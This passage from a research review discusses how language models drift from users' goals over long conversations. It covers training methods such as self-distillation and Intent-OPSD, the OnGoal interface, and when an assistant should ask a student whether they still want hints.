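KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, used in the drift measure described earlier. Suppose the only choice is between a hint and a finished sentence, and the teacher gives a hint 95% of the time. If the learner does so 60% of the time, the divergence is about 0.10. It falls to 0.005 once the learner reaches 90%. The learner gets a correction on every token of the answer, which gives it far more guidance than a single right-or-wrong score at the end.

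Before self-distillation, the researchers trained the models to wait or ask when they didn't have all the facts. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on math conversations from 44.7% to 55.6%. Self-distillation then raised it to 71.7%, about the same as the 71.5% the original model scored when given everything in one message. Across five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, accuracy in conversation reached 92% to 100% of the single-message level. Telling the models to wait for all the facts, without this training, was unreliable. It helped the largest model, Phi-4, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy to 31.3%.

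The simulated user in the main experiment never changes their mind. In a small additional test, the user gave false values and corrected them later. Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.5% on this test, against 71.0% on the same 20 problems without corrections. This suggests that the training doesn't make a model keep using the first value it is given. But the later value was always the right one, so a model that always used the latest number would have handled the corrections too.

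*MAIGO* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also trains the replies in the middle of a conversation. For these replies, the teacher sees the user's messages so far but none of the assistant's, so it can't repeat the assistant's earlier mistakes. Averaged over four kinds of task, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in conversation rose from 52.8% to 66.1%, while its single-message accuracy fell by less than a point.

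They also deleted an untrained model's earlier replies while keeping the user's messages, the comparison missing from the dispute about why models get lost. Accuracy rose from 60% to 78% in math and from 17% to 54% on tool calls, but only by about five points on database queries and programming. Earlier replies can evidently lower accuracy a lot, though Li and colleagues found a much smaller average effect when they blanked out replies in other conversations.

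Leaving out the assistant's side loses information when the user's decision depends on it. If the assistant asks, "Shall I write the conclusion?" and the student answers, "Yes, please", the student's words alone don't show what they agreed to. A teacher given only those words would guide the revision poorly. Another risk, noted by Zheng and colleagues, is that a model trained to hold on to requirements may also hold on to harmful ones.

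### Training on decisions and withdrawals

Chen and colleagues, whose onion problem tested accepted and rejected proposals, adapted self-distillation to users who reconsider, in a method called Intent-OPSD. The teacher gets the version of the task that matches the user's decision. If the user suggests 2 bags and then rejects the idea, the teacher gets a problem about 4 bags, and if the user accepts it, the teacher gets one about 2 bags. In both cases, the learner gets the whole conversation and must infer which version applies.

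Across four models and four kinds of task, this raised average accuracy by 10.81 points, compared with about seven points for ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the teacher's correct answers.

| Conversation | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Intent-OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No proposal | 46.1% | 55.6% | 59.4% |
| Neutral questions | 42.7% | 51.8% | 55.6% |
| Accepted proposal | 41.0% | 43.0% | 50.9% |
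| Rejected proposal | 31.5% | 39.1% | 38.6% |

After rejected proposals, the new method was no better than ordinary fine-tuning. For Qwen3-8B in math, accuracy after a rejection fell from 37.9% to 23.3%, while accuracy after an acceptance rose from 54.4% to 64.1%. This may be because the model became more likely to adopt whatever the user had proposed, which helps uptake but hurts retention.

Varshney and Yadav ran into the opposite problem when training made their model more likely to follow rules the user had withdrawn. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to write down the current rules and then follow them. On conversations like those in its training, it wrote the correct record 92% of the time. But on the 300 test conversations, relapse into withdrawn rules rose from 13% to 25%, while retention rose only from 80% to 85%. Even training on single messages without withdrawals raised both figures.

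They largely fixed this with a short extra stage of training. They collected 931 pairs of the model's own replies and trained it to prefer the better reply in each pair. In about 70% of the pairs, the worse reply followed a withdrawn rule. Relapse dropped to 9%, below its starting level, and retention ended at 83%. When all the pairs were about rules still in force, relapse went up. The full method also made the model worse on some ordinary tests of instruction following, and they could undo that loss only by giving up the improvement in relapse.

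Both methods need training conversations in which someone knows what the user wants at every turn. This is easy to know when the user wants bags of onions or sets a word limit. In the essay chat, someone would have to decide whether the student still wanted hints at turn 60, and the model would learn that person's judgment.

### Letting users see their goals

Another approach leaves the model as it is and helps the user notice when its replies stray from their goals. *OnGoal* (Coscia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a chat interface in which a second model lists the user's goals and marks whether each reply meets, contradicts or ignores them. Users can open an explanation for each verdict, lock a goal so that the software can't merge it with another, or mark it as complete.

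The researchers asked 20 people to write an article with a model's help for two imaginary bosses, one who wanted casual language and one who wanted formal. Ten used the full interface and ten used a plain chat with the goals listed beside it. On a five-point scale, people using the full interface rated the effort of reviewing earlier replies at 2.0, and people using the plain chat rated it at 3.2. There was no evidence that the full interface helped people meet more goals. By the software's count, replies met an average of 3.7 of the six goals with it and 3.8 without it.

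Participants rated the accuracy of the verdicts only 2.9 out of 5. One complained of "fighting the LLM for what I wanted". Another changed their mind after reading the software's explanation and decided that a reply had met a goal. That may have been a fair correction, but such explanations could also hide drift by persuading users that they got what they asked for.

The study can't show what happens when a user changes a goal, because the researchers entered and locked all six goals and disabled editing. Conversations also averaged only three to five turns. Outside the study, the software can replace a goal with a later one that contradicts it. In the essay chat, it might take "can you make this flow?" as a request for finished prose and delete the hints rule. Locking the rule would prevent this, but if the student later typed "write it out from now on" and forgot to unlock it, the interface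 would mark the correct reply as a violation.

### The essay chat with a reminder, a record and a question

Suppose the student types "can you make this flow?" at turn 60. They may still want hints, they may have changed their mind without saying so, or they may have written "write it out from now on" at turn 45. If each remedy works as designed, the assistant responds as follows:

| Remedy | Still wants hints | Changed their mind silently | Asked for finished text at turn 45 |
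|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder written at turn 1 | gives a hint | gives a hint, wrongly | gives a hint, wrongly |
| Record that changes only when the student says so | gives a hint | gives a hint, wrongly | writes the text |
| Record that also infers wishes from requests | may write the text, wrongly | writes the text | writes the text |
| Question to the student | asks, then gives a hint | asks, then writes the text | asks needlessly |

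Of these remedies, only the reminder fails a student who has clearly stated the change. A record based on explicit statements avoids that failure. Neither kind of record can reliably distinguish the first two students, because their messages may be identical. Telling them apart requires asking the question, which works if the student knows what they want and answers honestly.

There is little direct evidence on when to ask. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) distinguishes messages that are consistent with earlier requirements, messages that explicitly revise one, and messages that conflict with one without acknowledging it. An assistant could continue in the first case, update the record in the second and ask in the third. But this scheme judges one message at a time. Each of the student's forty requests for better wording is consistent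 with wanting hints, so an assistant that relied on the scheme might never ask. It would also need to count such requests, as in the calculation with odds, where asking became worthwhile at the 18th request.

Asking too often causes its own problems, as Kovacs and colleagues found when they varied how often HabitLab asked its users for a choice. In the essay chat, one question after a long run of requests is probably enough if the software adds the answer to the record. If the student replies, "hints for the arguments, but just fix the joins between paragraphs", that replaces the old rule, and the assistant has no reason to ask again at the next request.

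The wording of the question could affect a student's answer. "You said you wanted to learn to write this yourself. Do you still want that?" makes it awkward to say no, while "Shall I just write this part for you?" makes it easy to say yes. "Would you like a hint or a finished version?" is more neutral, though a student who has forgotten the opening message may need to see it before choosing.
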